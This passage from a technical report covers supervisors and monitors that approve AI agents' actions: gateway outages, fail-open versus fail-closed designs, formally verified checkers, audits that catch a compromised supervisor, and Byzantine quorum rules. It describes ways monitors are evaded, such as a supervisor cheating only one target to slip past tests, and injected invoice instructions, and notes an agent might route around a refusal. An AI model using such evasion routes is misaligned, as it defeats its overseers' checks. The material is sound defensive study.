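A supervisor that has to follow a long history of an agent's work might also lose track of it. An orchestrator that loses track usually fails to finish the task, which is a loss of liveness, but a supervisor that loses track could approve a forbidden payment. Zhu and colleagues did not test supervisors, though, and a supervisor that judges each action separately has less to keep track of.

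### Failures of shared model gateways

Many companies send their agents' requests to AI models through a shared service called an AI gateway, or model gateway. It typically checks who sent each request, holds the keys to the model providers' systems and forwards the request. This is only part of a supervisor's job, since the gateway doesn't judge, for example, whether an invoice is genuine. But if every request goes through the gateway, all the agents stop when it fails.

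Latitude's gateway failed for two hours and 22 minutes on 30 May 2025, and all customer traffic that went through it failed too. Latitude (2025) traced the outage to a surge of incoming requests, which caused a matching surge of calls to OpenAI and other model providers.

OpenRouter (2026) described two outages at its own gateway, lasting 38 minutes on 17 February 2026 and 35 minutes two days later. OpenRouter keeps recently checked customer keys in a cache, a fast temporary store run by another company. The cache failed and came back empty, and the main database couldn't handle the surge in lookups. At the worst point of the first outage, 80% to 90% of requests failed. Engineers initially blamed a simultaneous attack, and found the real cause only when the cache failed again with no attack under way.

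Separate products can share a point of failure too. On 25 July 2026 an incompatible configuration update at OpenAI disrupted an internal service that supports authentication. OpenAI (2026) reported that some users of ChatGPT, Codex and the OpenAI API had errors during two periods of about 51 and 34 minutes.

These outages ended when the service came back, but the effects of a compromise last longer. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program, to a public software library. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they contained code to steal passwords, cloud keys and other credentials. The library blocked them after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed either version to replace every credential on the affected machine, because removing the program would not recover credentials it had already sent out. Users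 of the official packaged gateway were safe because it specified exact versions of its components and so did not pick up the new releases.

All of these accounts come from the companies, who choose which failures to publish. The accounts show that shared gateways do fail, and for how long, but not how often.

### Failing open and failing closed

Whether a system should fail closed or fail open depends on what a delay costs compared with an unchecked action.

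Suppose the company pays ten invoices an hour and one invoice in a thousand is a €40,000 fraud. An outage as long as Latitude's would affect about 24 invoices. If the system failed open, and the supervisor would normally have caught every fraud, the expected loss would be 24 × 0.001 × €40,000 = €960. If it failed closed, 24 suppliers would get their money a couple of hours late, which costs almost nothing. Failing open could be the better choice for an agent that restarts crashed hospital servers, where two hours of refusals might do more harm than a few unnecessary restarts.

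The €960 figure assumes that frauds arrive at random. A fraudster who noticed or caused an outage could send many false invoices while it lasted. Failing open thus lets an attack on liveness become an attack on safety. Failing closed prevents this, but it lets anyone who can take down the supervisor stop all the agents. For payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, failing closed is usually the better default.

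If SAGA's supervisor crashes, an agent with a valid token can keep talking to its contact until the token expires, but an agent without one can't start a new conversation. Longer-lived tokens let more work continue during an outage. They also let a hijacked agent stay active for longer, because users can't tell the supervisor to block an agent while the supervisor is down.

A system can also fall back on a person. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a Claude Code session that cannot use the automatic approver starts in manual mode, where the user approves actions. If repeated refusals require a human decision but the agent is running unattended, Claude Code ends the process. Falling back on a person lets some work continue, but the person may be a weak check, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed.

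People may also bypass a supervisor that gets in their way. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts. A supervisor that fails closed too often could encourage its users to bypass it, and they would then have no check even when it was working.

A supervisor that fails closed should also give the right reason for refusing. During OpenRouter's outages, many valid customers got the message "User not found", and some spent time looking for faults in their own settings. In such cases, OpenRouter now reports that the service is unavailable. An accurate message could matter even more for an AI agent, which may respond to a refusal by looking for another way to do the task when it only needs to wait.

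Neither default helps when a compromised or fooled supervisor keeps answering.

### Dividing the agents between several supervisors

A company can limit the damage from one failure by partitioning its agents into groups, each with its own supervisor. Suppose one supervisor oversees 200 agents and has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. A failure exposes all 200, so the average is 0.01 × 200 = 2 exposed agents a year. If four supervisors each oversee 50 agents and have the same 1% chance of failing, one failure exposes only 50 agents, but the average is still 4 × 0.01 × 50 = 2.

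If k supervisors share N agents equally and each supervisor fails in a given year with probability p, each failure exposes N/k agents, and the average number exposed per year is pN, whatever the value of k. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Supervisors | Agents exposed per failure | Chance of at least one failure a year | Average agents exposed a year |
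|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| 4 | 50 | 3.9% | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 18.2% | 2 |
| 200 | 1 | 86.6% | 2 |

Partitioning therefore replaces a rare large loss with more frequent small ones. This is a good trade for a company that can survive a small loss but not a large one. If each exposed agent costs €40,000, one failure costs €8 million with a single supervisor and €2 million with four. A company that could absorb at most €2 million would have a 1% chance of ruin each year with one supervisor. With four, it would be ruined only if at least two failed in the same year, which has a probability of about 0.06%.

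Partitioning is a bad choice when the failure of any one supervisor is enough to cause the whole loss. If all four supervisors hold the password to the same bank account, partitioning raises the yearly chance of losing that password from 1% to 3.9%. Each supervisor should therefore hold only the credentials and data that its own agents need.

Laws and colleagues estimate that compromising one of n partitions would affect roughly 1/n of SAGA's records. The harm could still spread, because an untraceable agent registered in that partition might contact agents in the others if their policies allowed it.

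LiteLLM is applying the same idea to the system that builds its software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that all the steps used to run in one shared environment, where a compromised security scanner could reach the credentials for publishing new versions. The company is now separating unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. In a separate incident at Respan, a platform that stores customers' keys to AI models, a compromise exposed the keys of about 4.5% of platform users but did not affect its enterprise environments.

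The calculation for four supervisors also assumes that they fail independently. If all four install the same faulty update or rely on the same authentication service, one fault can expose all 200 agents.

Partitioning also doesn't make individual decisions more trustworthy. The payment agent still has one supervisor with a 1% chance of failing that year, and if that supervisor wrongly approves the transfer, the other three never receive the request.

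## Checking and proving a single supervisor

Dividing agents among several supervisors still leaves each decision to one of them. A company can make that supervisor more dependable by keeping it simple enough for engineers to prove what it will do. Such a proof removes some faults before the supervisor starts running. The company can also monitor the running supervisor for wrong answers, which shortens the time a remaining fault can do harm.

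### Trinity's labels and divided agent

The gate in which fixed code allows or denies each proposed action is part of Bhattarai and Vu's Trinity Defense Architecture. A gate that checked only the type of action could allow an email that contained a secret, so Trinity also tracks where information came from. A trusted component labels each document, memory entry and tool result, for example as untrusted, internal or confidential. Before any data moves, a checker compares the labels of the source and destination and blocks confidential material from reaching a less protected place. Releasing such material requires a separate, logged "declassify" action.

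Trinity also splits the agent into a planner and a worker. The planner reads the invoices and web pages but can only propose actions. The worker carries out the actions that the gate allows and receives labelled summaries or extracted fields instead of the original documents. An instruction hidden in an invoice may still mislead the planner, but it cannot trigger a payment directly. A false account number could reach the worker as an ordinary extracted field, so the gate's rule about changed accounts is still necessary.

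Bhattarai and Vu use a theorem to support their claim that a trained model cannot rule out successful attacks. The theorem depends on an attacker being able to imitate any marker that sets trusted instructions apart. It does not establish how likely such an attack is to succeed, so it does not show that trained defences are useless.

Trinity's trusted computing base has five parts: a parser for proposals, a policy engine, the labeller and flow checker, the adapters that call tools, and an append-only log. None of them may contain a language model. The design's targets for future tests include no executed policy violations on standard injection tests, fewer than 5% of legitimate actions blocked, and a median decision time under 50 milliseconds.

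### Approvals that an agent can spend only once

Permission rules often let an agent reuse a permission. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) prevents this with a Petri net, a diagram of places that hold marks and transitions that represent actions. A transition can fire only if the places that feed it hold enough marks. Firing removes those marks and adds marks elsewhere.

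For the payment agent, each confirmation from a supplier could add one mark to a place called "confirmed", and each payment to a changed account could remove one. If the place starts empty, it holds

M = (confirmations so far) − (payments so far)

marks. M can't fall below zero, so the agent can never make more of these payments than there are confirmations. A mark can also carry a digest of the approved item, so the agent cannot spend a confirmation for one account on a payment to another.

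Gu and Zhu call the whole checking component an execution harness. This supervisor lets a proposal through only if it passes four checks:

1. The interface can match the proposal to a specific transition in the net.
2. A validator accepts the arguments, for instance by checking the payee against a list.
3. The net holds the marks that the transition needs.
4. A precomputed table permits the transition in the current state.

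The table accounts for events that the supervisor cannot refuse, such as a tool's result, a human decision or a sudden incident. To build it, an algorithm starts with every reachable state except the forbidden ones. It removes any state from which one of these events could lead outside the remaining set, and any state from which the task can no longer finish. It repeats both steps until nothing changes. At run time, the supervisor permits only actions that stay within the remaining states.

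This procedure can expose a bad workflow before anyone runs it. Gu and Zhu modelled an agent that releases software, with a rule against publishing during a freeze. In one version, a rollout finished automatically once started. If an incident froze releases halfway through, the supervisor could not stop the publication, so the only safe choice was to refuse every rollout. When they added a separate "publish" step that the supervisor could refuse, 30 of the 32 reachable states were safe, and the agent could release software. A payment system would similarly need a final release step that the supervisor can still refuse after the agent has prepared the transfer.

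They also tested the net with a script that tried to deploy without approval, running 10,000 episodes at each rate of injected instructions. The supervisor let no unauthorised deployment through, because its design prevents a deployment from firing without an approval mark. Simulated classifiers that caught 70% or 90% of injections let an unauthorised deployment through in about 15% of episodes even when there were no injections, because the script sometimes proposed a deployment too early on its own. A more informative result is that the supervisor refused about 1.5 harmless but premature actions per episode. The script always carried on after a refusal, but a language model might give up.

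Refusals also cost money when the agent keeps trying. Suppose an agent chooses a permitted detour half the time, and once there it asks for a forbidden action on 99% of its attempts. In Gu and Zhu's model, the agent needs an average of 51 model calls to finish the task if the supervisor allows the detour, but only two if the supervisor refuses it. Both supervisors are equally safe, so a stricter supervisor can sometimes disrupt the agent less.

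### From the net to the running system

A proof about a Petri net applies to a real payment system only if the net matches the system. Gu and Zhu list four assumptions, the last in two parts, and give a failure case for each to show that none can be dropped. The table adapts their cases to payments.

| Assumption | What goes wrong if it fails |
|---|---|
| The net starts in the right state | It already holds a confirmation that no supplier gave |
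| Each step in the net matches the real step | The interface treats a transfer to a new account as one to the old account |
| The forbidden states cover all the harm | Nobody marked a payment to an unconfirmed account as forbidden |
| Every important action goes through the supervisor | The agent has its own bank login |
| The supervisor learns of every outside event | A supplier reports fraud, but the report never reaches the net |

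Sandboxing and careful control of credentials can enforce the condition in the fourth row. The one in the last row is harder to enforce, because the supervisor cannot react to an event it never receives. Gu and Zhu suggest that the supervisor query the source directly before admitting an action, for instance to check whether a freeze is in force. They consider the interface the most error-prone part in practice.

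### What Gopinath's hierarchy proves

Proving properties of a system becomes harder as it grows, because each new component can interact with all the others. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) gives a way to prove properties of a hierarchy one level at a time. Lean, a programming language with a small program that checks proofs, has verified the result.

In this model, every component has a state, a condition the state must always meet, a rule for permitted changes, and a vote to accept or reject each proposed change. A component is "faithful" if every change it accepts follows its rule and preserves its condition, and every change it makes alone also preserves the condition. A parent component, called a clock, commits a joint change only when all its children accept the change and the parent's own requirements hold. The clock may also let one child make some changes alone.

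The main theorem requires two kinds of local proof. The first shows that each component at the bottom of the hierarchy is faithful and meets its specification. The second shows, for each level above, that the parent's rules preserve its condition and meet its specification, assuming its children meet theirs. Together, these imply that the whole hierarchy is faithful and meets the top-level specification. The proof works upwards from the lowest level, so it covers a hierarchy of any depth. Because the proofs are local, engineers who replace one component can prove the new one against the same specification without redoing the proofs above it.

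Gopinath applies this to a team of AI agents. The agents may propose anything, and the proof does not depend on how they reason. A joint change needs every party's vote and a signed record from the supervisor that exactly matches the proposal, and it must satisfy a fixed safety condition, the guardrail. If the team's shared work starts safe, it stays safe under every change the model permits.

One of Gopinath's examples shows that a system can be "safe" under the theorem and still accept an action its supervisor would have refused. Two agents share a budget of 10, and the supervisor signs only totals of up to 5. One agent spends 2 with the supervisor's signature. The other receives permission to act alone and spends 6. The total of 8 is within the guardrail, so the system accepts it without asking the supervisor. The fault, if there is one, is that the guardrail allows more than the supervisor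 would.

The theorem does not guarantee that a supervisor can withdraw an agent's permission to act alone. Withdrawal works only if the supervisor's own voting rule accepts it, and Gopinath constructs a rule that rejects every withdrawal. A company that relies on withdrawal must prove separately that it will work. The theorem also does not guarantee liveness, since a component can meet all the requirements and still never have a permitted action to take. Finally, the theorem does not cover a running agent system, because Gopinath leaves to future work the task of showing that real programs, messages and storage behave as the model requires.

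### What still needs trust after a proof

Even with a proof of the decision rule, a company still has to trust that the running code follows the rule, that the computer runs the code correctly, and that the policy is sound.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) narrows the gap between proof and code. The system, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, supervises agents that type commands into a computer. Its policy is a Lean program, and the proofs are about the same definition that runs as the check, so no programmer has to translate the proved policy into running code.

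It is hard to tell from a command's text what the command will do. Tether therefore runs each command on a temporary copy of the file system, holds back its network requests and records its calls to the operating system. It identifies which files the command read, copied or tried to send, and checks these actions against the policy. If the policy allows the actions, Tether makes the changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them. Because Tether keeps labels between commands, it can allow an agent to upload a report, then refuse the same upload after the agent copies a confidential inventory into that report.

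Across two coding benchmarks with 344 attack runs and 1,590 harmless ones, a single policy blocked every attack within Tether's scope. It wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless in-scope runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. The scope excludes attacks that break no information-flow rule, however harmful their purpose. It also excludes actions that depend on systems Tether can't trace, such as an outside database, although Tether can detect and block them.

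Tether's guarantee also depends on the step that turns operating-system calls into actions. This step is designed to be cautious, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that information passed between them, even if none did. Sistla and colleagues tested the step with large numbers of generated inputs (fuzzing), but they still list the step among the trusted parts. The other trusted parts are the operating system's kernel, the tracing layer, the temporary file system, the network proxy, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime.

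An intruder who controls the host machine could switch off or replace a correct supervisor, but proofs usually exclude this case. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the standard threat model, in which the attacker may know the policy but cannot change it, bypass the supervisor or disable it. *Proof of Execution* (2026) is more open about such conditions. Its bound on how often its check can be wrong includes separate error terms for its deployment assumptions, so a reader can see how much of the guarantee depends on them. The paper derives its strongest assumption, that the record of actions is complete, from a design in which only the component that carries out actions holds the credentials for them. This design is easier to inspect than a general promise that nothing bypasses the record.

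Evidence from older software suggests that faults tend to survive in the parts a proof leaves out. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, with a machine-checked proof that the translation is correct. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that none of the bugs found in CompCert were in the verified parts, and that most were in the final stage, which expands and prints the machine instructions. CompCert still had far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. In an AI supervisor, the corresponding places to check are the interface that reads a proposal and the adapter that turns an approval into a tool call.

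The specification can also be wrong. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) examined a code library from Amazon Web Services that engineers had already verified, and found serious mistakes in the specifications. One may have gone unnoticed for several years because a check of which lines the verification covered had missed it. Some specifications passed vacuously, meaning that no case ever tested the condition. A payment rule could fail in the same way if it compared the account on an invoice with a second copy of that invoice instead of with the supplier file. The rule would never detect a changed account, even if a proof that the supervisor enforces it were correct.

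Writing the right policy for an AI agent is harder than for most software, because people state their wishes in ordinary language. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes translating these wishes into formal rules automatically, but identifies several unsolved problems. For example, a phrase such as "the supplier's usual account" needs an exact meaning in the company's records before anyone can judge whether the translation is right. Until researchers solve these problems, someone who understands the business has to review the policy.

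### Test requests with known answers

Run-time checks can detect that an intruder has taken over a supervisor, even if its original code was proved correct. Laws and colleagues designed two such checks for SAGA, the registry that controls which agents may contact each other.

In SAGA-AUD, ordinary users test the supervisor with requests whose correct answers they know:

- A user tries to register with invalid credentials, which the supervisor should reject.
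- A user registers an agent, revokes it and then tries to reach it, which should fail.
- A user registers two agents whose policies forbid contact, and the supervisor should keep them apart.
- A user registers two agents whose policies allow contact, and the supervisor should connect them.

One wrong answer is enough to raise an alarm, and the operator can then restart the supervisor from a clean copy. Users need no special access or help from the operator, but they must trust their own software. The method works only if the supervisor can't distinguish tests from real requests, because a compromised supervisor could otherwise answer the tests correctly and still give wrong answers to real requests.

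Laws and colleagues recommend that auditors hide their tests by using normal accounts and client software and imitating the timing and variety of real activity. Four tests every 15 seconds come to 23,040 a day, which would make any one account conspicuous. If a thousand users shared the work, each would run about 23 a day. SAGA allows only one identity per person, so the auditors would have to recruit those users rather than create extra accounts.

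### How quickly testing finds a dishonest supervisor

Suppose a compromised supervisor misbehaves on each request with probability α, and a test that meets such misbehaviour detects it with probability q. One test then raises the alarm with probability αq. If a cycle contains m independent tests, all of them miss with probability (1 − αq)ᵐ, so the chance of detection in that cycle is

s = 1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ.

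When each cycle has the same chance s of success, the average number of cycles until the first success is 1/s. With δ as the length of a cycle, the expected time to detection is

δ / (1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ).

Laws and colleagues use m = 4, q = 1 and δ = 15. They give no unit for δ, but they apply it to windows of 60 seconds, so it must be in seconds. If the supervisor misbehaves on 10% of requests, s = 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344, and detection takes an average of 15/0.344 ≈ 44 seconds.

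| Requests answered wrongly | Average time to detection | Time for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 seconds | 1 minute |
| 10% | 44 seconds | 2 minutes 45 seconds |
| 1% | 6 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 0.1% | 63 minutes | 4.8 hours |

A supervisor that cheats less often takes longer to catch, but it does not harm many more people in that time. Suppose it handles ten real requests a second and four tests every 15 seconds, or about 38 real requests for every test. On average, about 38 real users then receive a wrong answer before the first alarm, whether the supervisor cheats on 1% of requests or 0.1%. Auditors can reduce that number only by raising the proportion of tests. If tests made up a quarter of all requests, an average of three real users would receive wrong answers before the alarm.

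The formula assumes that the supervisor treats everyone alike. An intruder who wanted to defraud one company could have the supervisor cheat only that company. Other people's tests would then always pass, even if the supervisor could not tell which requests were tests. The company could test the supervisor with its own agents, but it would probably still miss a supervisor that cheated on only one payment. The experiments did not examine this case, because Laws and colleagues applied their attacks to all users and agents.

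In their benchmark, SAGA with auditing handled about 85% as many of the most common requests as plain SAGA when the tests made up 25% of the total load. Four tests every 15 seconds would be a far smaller share of a busy supervisor's load, and would presumably slow it less.

### Comparing requests with database changes

SAGA-MON examines every logged action instead of a sample. A trusted proxy records each request to the supervisor and each response, and a separate program, the verifier, reads the changes that reach the database. Each request carries an identifier that also appears on the resulting change.

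The verifier works through both records in order. If the supervisor sent a user confirmation that it had revoked an agent but the database shows no revocation, the verifier reports a suppressed request. If a change has no matching request, someone injected it. If there is both a request and a change, the verifier checks that the change is the one the user asked for. It also keeps its own copy of what the database should contain and uses this to check whether each permission or refusal followed the contact policy, so it can detect illegitimate refusals as well as forbidden contacts.

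A genuine change may take a moment to arrive, so the verifier waits for a set time, W, before it raises an alarm. Laws and colleagues chose 100 milliseconds for a supervisor on the east coast of the United States and a database on the west coast. In their tests, SAGA-MON detected every injected attack, with a brief delay, and retained about 95% of plain SAGA's throughput. In a trial with agents in Europe and Asia, the supervisor's part of the work took 0.32 to 0.34 seconds for plain SAGA and both checked versions, while the language models' part took 8 to 34 seconds.

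SAGA-MON requires much more trust than SAGA-AUD does. It needs a complete record of the traffic, an accurate view of the database and a verifier that no intruder controls. When the supervisor runs on several machines, the analysis also relies on Raft to give the verifier one agreed log. The Raft leader could falsify that log, so the independent record of traffic is needed to detect any falsification.

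The published steps also do not compare a new user's registration with the answer from the outside identity service, so a supervisor that skipped the identity check could still leave matching records of the request and the new account. SAGA-AUD tests for this by trying to register with invalid credentials, which is a good reason to use both methods.

Neither method is likely to expose a supervisor that is merely fooled. The request, the approval and the database change will all agree even if the supplier file contains a forged confirmation. Test requests could include forged confirmations, but they would measure only how well the supervisor resists the forgeries the testers had thought of.

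### Payments that cannot wait for an alarm

Both methods report misbehaviour after it has happened. That is useful when the operator can undo the damage, for example by restoring a contact policy. But if a transfer becomes final within ten seconds, an alarm after 44 seconds can protect only later payments. Gopinath points out more generally that periodic monitoring alone cannot protect an irreversible action if the condition it checks may fail just before the action.

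The company could hold each payment until the checks had time to work. According to the table, auditing needs a delay of nearly three minutes for a 99% chance of catching a supervisor that cheats on 10% of requests. Even with that delay, the auditors would find nothing if the supervisor cheated on only one chosen payment. SAGA-MON would work better here because it checks every action. A payment could wait a fraction of a second for the verifier to confirm that the approval followed the policy, much as the release agent waits at its "publish" step.

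Waiting for the verifier makes it part of the trusted computing base. If the verifier crashes, payments stop, provided the system fails closed. False alarms could also stop payments. At 100 requests a second, if just one genuine request in a million exceeded the waiting time, there would be a false alarm about every 2.8 hours, and the operator might restart the supervisor each time. A longer waiting time would reduce these alarms but delay every payment.

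The monitoring system is also a tempting target. It has to read the traffic after decryption, so an intruder there could see the same passwords and email addresses as an intruder in the supervisor. Laws and colleagues suggest that the cloud operator run the monitoring, although dishonest insiders at the cloud provider are one reason they distrust the supervisor. A separate organisation could run it but would need access to the same private data.

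A verifier that can stop a payment is in effect a second supervisor. If each has a 1% chance of being compromised, independently of the other, an intruder has a 0.01% chance of controlling both. The chance of controlling at least one, which is enough to block payments, rises from 1% to about 2%. If the same employees administer both, the chances are not independent, and the 0.01% estimate is too low.

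## How several supervisors decide when some may lie

If one of two supervisors approves a payment and the other refuses it, the gateway, which collects verdicts and allows or blocks the payment, can't tell which supervisor is wrong. A third supervisor can break the tie if all three are looking at the same payment. But a dishonest supervisor can equivocate, telling different parties different things, and then even three supervisors may be too few.

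### Four supervisors and one liar

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, worked out how many parties a group needs to withstand a given number of liars. They imagined generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the other generals, the lieutenants. Some of the generals are traitors, possibly including the commander. A solution has to meet two conditions:

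- All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant follows the order that the commander sent.

Now suppose four supervisors, A, B, C and D, oversee the payment agent, and at most one of them lies. A has phoned the supplier about the new bank account and sends the result to the other three. Each of B, C and D tells the other two what it heard from A, then accepts the majority result among its three reports.

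If the supplier denied the change and D is the liar, A sends "denied" to everyone. B hears "denied" from A and C and "confirmed" from D, so it settles on "denied". C does the same.

If A is the liar, it might send "confirmed" to B and C and "denied" to D. After B, C and D exchange reports, each has two reports of "confirmed" and one of "denied", so all three settle on "confirmed". This meets the first condition, that they agree, even though "confirmed" is false.

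The supervisors should therefore not depend on one phone call. Each can check the account itself and share its verdict in the same way. The honest supervisors then all hold the same list of four verdicts, at least three of which are honest. A majority vote gives the right answer if the honest supervisors judged correctly. On a question of judgement, such as whether a price is reasonable, the honest supervisors may be split, and the liar can then change the outcome. Lamport and colleagues accept this because, they argue, neither choice is clearly bad when loyal generals are almost evenly divided.

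### Why three are too few

The method fails without D. Suppose A tells B "confirmed", but C tells B that A said "denied". B cannot tell whether A sent conflicting messages or C is misreporting. The second condition requires B to follow A's direct message if A is honest, and since B can't rule that out, it has to follow that message whenever the reports conflict. The same applies to C. If A is in fact the liar, B settles on "confirmed" and C on "denied". *Byzantine agreement is impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2019), a post on the distributed computing blog Decentralized Thoughts, describes the difficulty in similar terms, with two parties accusing each other without proof and the third unable to decide whom to trust.

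The same limit applies to larger groups. Suppose six supervisors could withstand two liars. Three companies could then run two supervisors each, and one dishonest company would control only two, so the three companies could withstand one liar among them, which is impossible. In general, withstanding f liars takes at least 3f + 1 parties.

Requiring only approximate agreement does not let the group tolerate more liars. Lamport and colleagues proved that the same limit applies when the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another. It also applies to supervisors that exchange risk scores and only need to end up with similar ones.

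Signatures let three supervisors reach agreement even if one lies, provided that messages arrive on time. If A signs its reports, B and C can show each other what they received. Two conflicting reports with A's signature prove that A lied, and B and C can then fall back on a default, such as refusing the payment.

On the internet, however, an honest supervisor's message may arrive late. Suppose there are two correct-looking invoices for the same delivery, and any two signatures out of three release a payment. A sees and signs one invoice, C sees and signs the other, and B dishonestly signs both. If messages between A and C are slow, each payment has two signatures before A and C learn of each other's invoices, and the company pays twice. A cannot require a reply from C before signing, because if C has crashed, A would wait forever.

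Decentralized Thoughts' *On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n=3f in partial synchrony* (2019) turns this into a proof by comparing three situations:

1. C has crashed. A and B both start with the value 1 and must eventually decide on 1 without C.
2. A has crashed. B and C both start with 0 and must eventually decide on 0 without A.
3. Nobody has crashed, but B is lying and messages between A and C are late. B behaves towards A as in the first situation and towards C as in the second.

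In the third situation, A sees exactly what it would see in the first, so it decides on 1. C sees what it would see in the second, so it decides on 0. Signatures cannot prevent this, because B did sign both statements. The proof depends on both a liar and long delays. If supervisors can crash but not lie, or if every message arrives within a known time, a group can withstand faults in any minority of its members.

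### Quorums that share an honest supervisor

With four supervisors, the company can require three signatures for each payment. Two conflicting payments would need six signatures, so at least two supervisors would have to sign both. At most one supervisor lies, and an honest supervisor signs only one payment per delivery, so at most one of the two payments can go through.

A set of supervisors whose agreement is enough for a decision is called a quorum. Suppose that n supervisors include at most f liars and that a quorum has q members. The liars may stay silent, so the system can make progress only if

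q ≤ n − f.

Any two quorums share at least 2q − n members. At least one of these is certain to be honest only if

2q − n ≥ f + 1.

The largest quorum that the first condition allows is n − f. Substituting this into the second condition gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1. When n = 3f + 1, a quorum has 2f + 1 members and any two quorums share at least f + 1. Withstanding two liars takes seven supervisors with quorums of five, and withstanding three takes ten with quorums of seven.

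The overlap prevents two conflicting decisions, but it doesn't guarantee that the group reaches one. If two honest supervisors sign the first invoice, one signs the second and the liar stays silent, neither invoice gets three signatures. This may be acceptable if payments get stuck only when the agent shows different invoices to different supervisors, but a group that must settle on one outcome needs a way to try again.

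Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, provided one that works over networks such as the internet. Their method keeps several copies of a service in step:

1. One copy, the primary, gives a request a number and sends it to the others.
2. Each of the others announces which request it has received under that number.
3. Once a copy has matching messages from 2f + 1 copies, counting the primary and itself, it announces that it is ready to commit.
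4. Once it has 2f + 1 matching commit messages, it carries out the request and replies.
5. The client accepts a result after f + 1 copies have sent the same one.

In the last step, f + 1 replies are enough because at least one comes from an honest copy, which replies only after the group has agreed. If the primary stalls, the other copies replace it. Late messages cannot make the honest copies disagree, but the service makes progress only if delays do not grow indefinitely. Castro and Liskov add that, for a given f, running more than 3f + 1 copies slows the service without letting it withstand more faults.

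They assume that copies fail independently. To make this plausible, they recommend that each copy run different software and have its own administrator and root password. Their method does not protect privacy, because a single dishonest copy can leak everything it knows.

Each decision can involve only some of the supervisors. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) constructs quorums in which the busiest of n servers handles 1/√n of the requests, up to a constant factor. With 100 supervisors, that is on the order of a tenth.

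### When fewer supervisors are enough

Many checks on a payment are simpler than the generals' problem. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) uses results from distributed computing to sort the checks that AI monitors (here, supervisors) perform. The number of supervisors needed depends on the type of check.

| Type of check | Example | Supervisors needed to withstand f liars | Matching verdicts needed |
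|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict carries its own proof | A signed order names a different payee | f + 1 | 1 |
| One fixed proposal, one right answer | The payee and amount match the order | 2f + 1 | f + 1 |
| A matter of judgement, or an agent that shows different versions | An email is appropriate to send | 3f + 1 | 2f + 1 |

In the second row, every supervisor sees the same payment and the check has one right answer. Any f + 1 approvals include at least one from an honest supervisor, which approves only correct payments. All n − f honest supervisors eventually approve a correct payment, so the rule works if n − f ≥ f + 1, which means n ≥ 2f + 1. The supervisors don't have to communicate with each other, and delays can only postpone a payment.

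A company can often arrange for every supervisor to see the same payment. In Zanolini's tests, the agent submits its action once, to the gateway, which forwards identical copies to all the supervisors. The agent can still lie about the payment, but it cannot show different versions to different supervisors. This protection depends on the gateway forwarding the same unaltered action to every supervisor.

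Matters of judgement need more supervisors because two honest supervisors may give different verdicts. Suppose A approves an email, C refuses it, and B, the liar, tells the mail system that it approves and the audit log that it refuses. The mail system then has two approvals out of three and the audit log has two refusals, so the company sends an email that its records list as refused. With four supervisors and quorums of three, at most one of the two verdicts can reach a quorum, even if one supervisor lies.

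At the other extreme, one honest supervisor is enough if its verdict comes with a proof that anyone can check. A supervisor that finds a signed purchase order naming a different payee can attach it to its refusal. The gateway can then verify the signature without having to trust the supervisor. Augustine and colleagues used the same principle to let one honest worker outweigh any number of dishonest ones. But if only refusals come with a proof, the gateway must wait long enough for an honest supervisor to send a refusal before it lets a payment through.

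### How many of four should approve

A company with four supervisors could require from one to four approvals. The table shows what happens under each rule when one supervisor is faulty. The last two columns instead show the chance that intruders control enough supervisors to approve a false payment or to block a correct one, assuming they have a 1% chance of compromising each supervisor, independently of the others.

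| Approvals required | All supervisors see the same payment | Supervisors may see different versions | Chance of control over approvals | Chance of power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Live but unsafe | Live but unsafe | 3.9% | 0.000001% |
| 2 | Safe and live | Live but unsafe | 0.06% | 0.0004% |
| 3 | Safe and live | Safe and live | 0.0004% | 0.06% |
| 4 | Safe but not live | Safe but not live | 0.000001% | 3.9% |

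The faulty supervisor can release a false payment alone if only one approval is required, and it can block every payment by not responding if four are required. Many security designs nevertheless require every check to pass, which is the rule in the last row.

If all the supervisors see the same payment and the check has one right answer, requiring either two or three approvals works. Under the two-approval rule, payments continue even if two supervisors are down, but two compromised supervisors can steal money. Under the three-approval rule, two compromised supervisors can only block payments. Three approvals are usually better for transfers a company can't reverse, while two may be better for an agent that restarts crashed hospital servers.

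If supervisors may see different versions of a payment, only the three-approval rule is both safe and live. In the table, a rule is live if it lets through payments that the agent presents consistently. Under the two-approval rule, two supervisors could sign one invoice and two the other, and the company would pay twice even if all four were honest. With three supervisors, two approvals is the only rule that is both safe and live with one fault, and it works only if they all see the same payment.

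The gateway can let a payment through as soon as enough approvals arrive, without counting refusals, because later verdicts can't make the approvals insufficient. Some supervisors may never answer, so it can set a deadline and refuse the payment if too few approvals have arrived by then. If no more supervisors are faulty than the rule allows for, an approved payment was correct, but a refused one may also have been correct if its approvals were slow to arrive.

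### Threshold signatures

If the gateway counts the signatures, an intruder in the gateway could ignore the count. The tool itself, such as the bank's payment interface, can check the signatures instead. It can verify each supervisor's signature separately, or it can require a threshold signature, a single signature that only a large enough group of supervisors can produce together. With a threshold signature, the tool stores one public key and accepts only commands that carry a valid signature for it. Each supervisor holds only a share of the matching private key.

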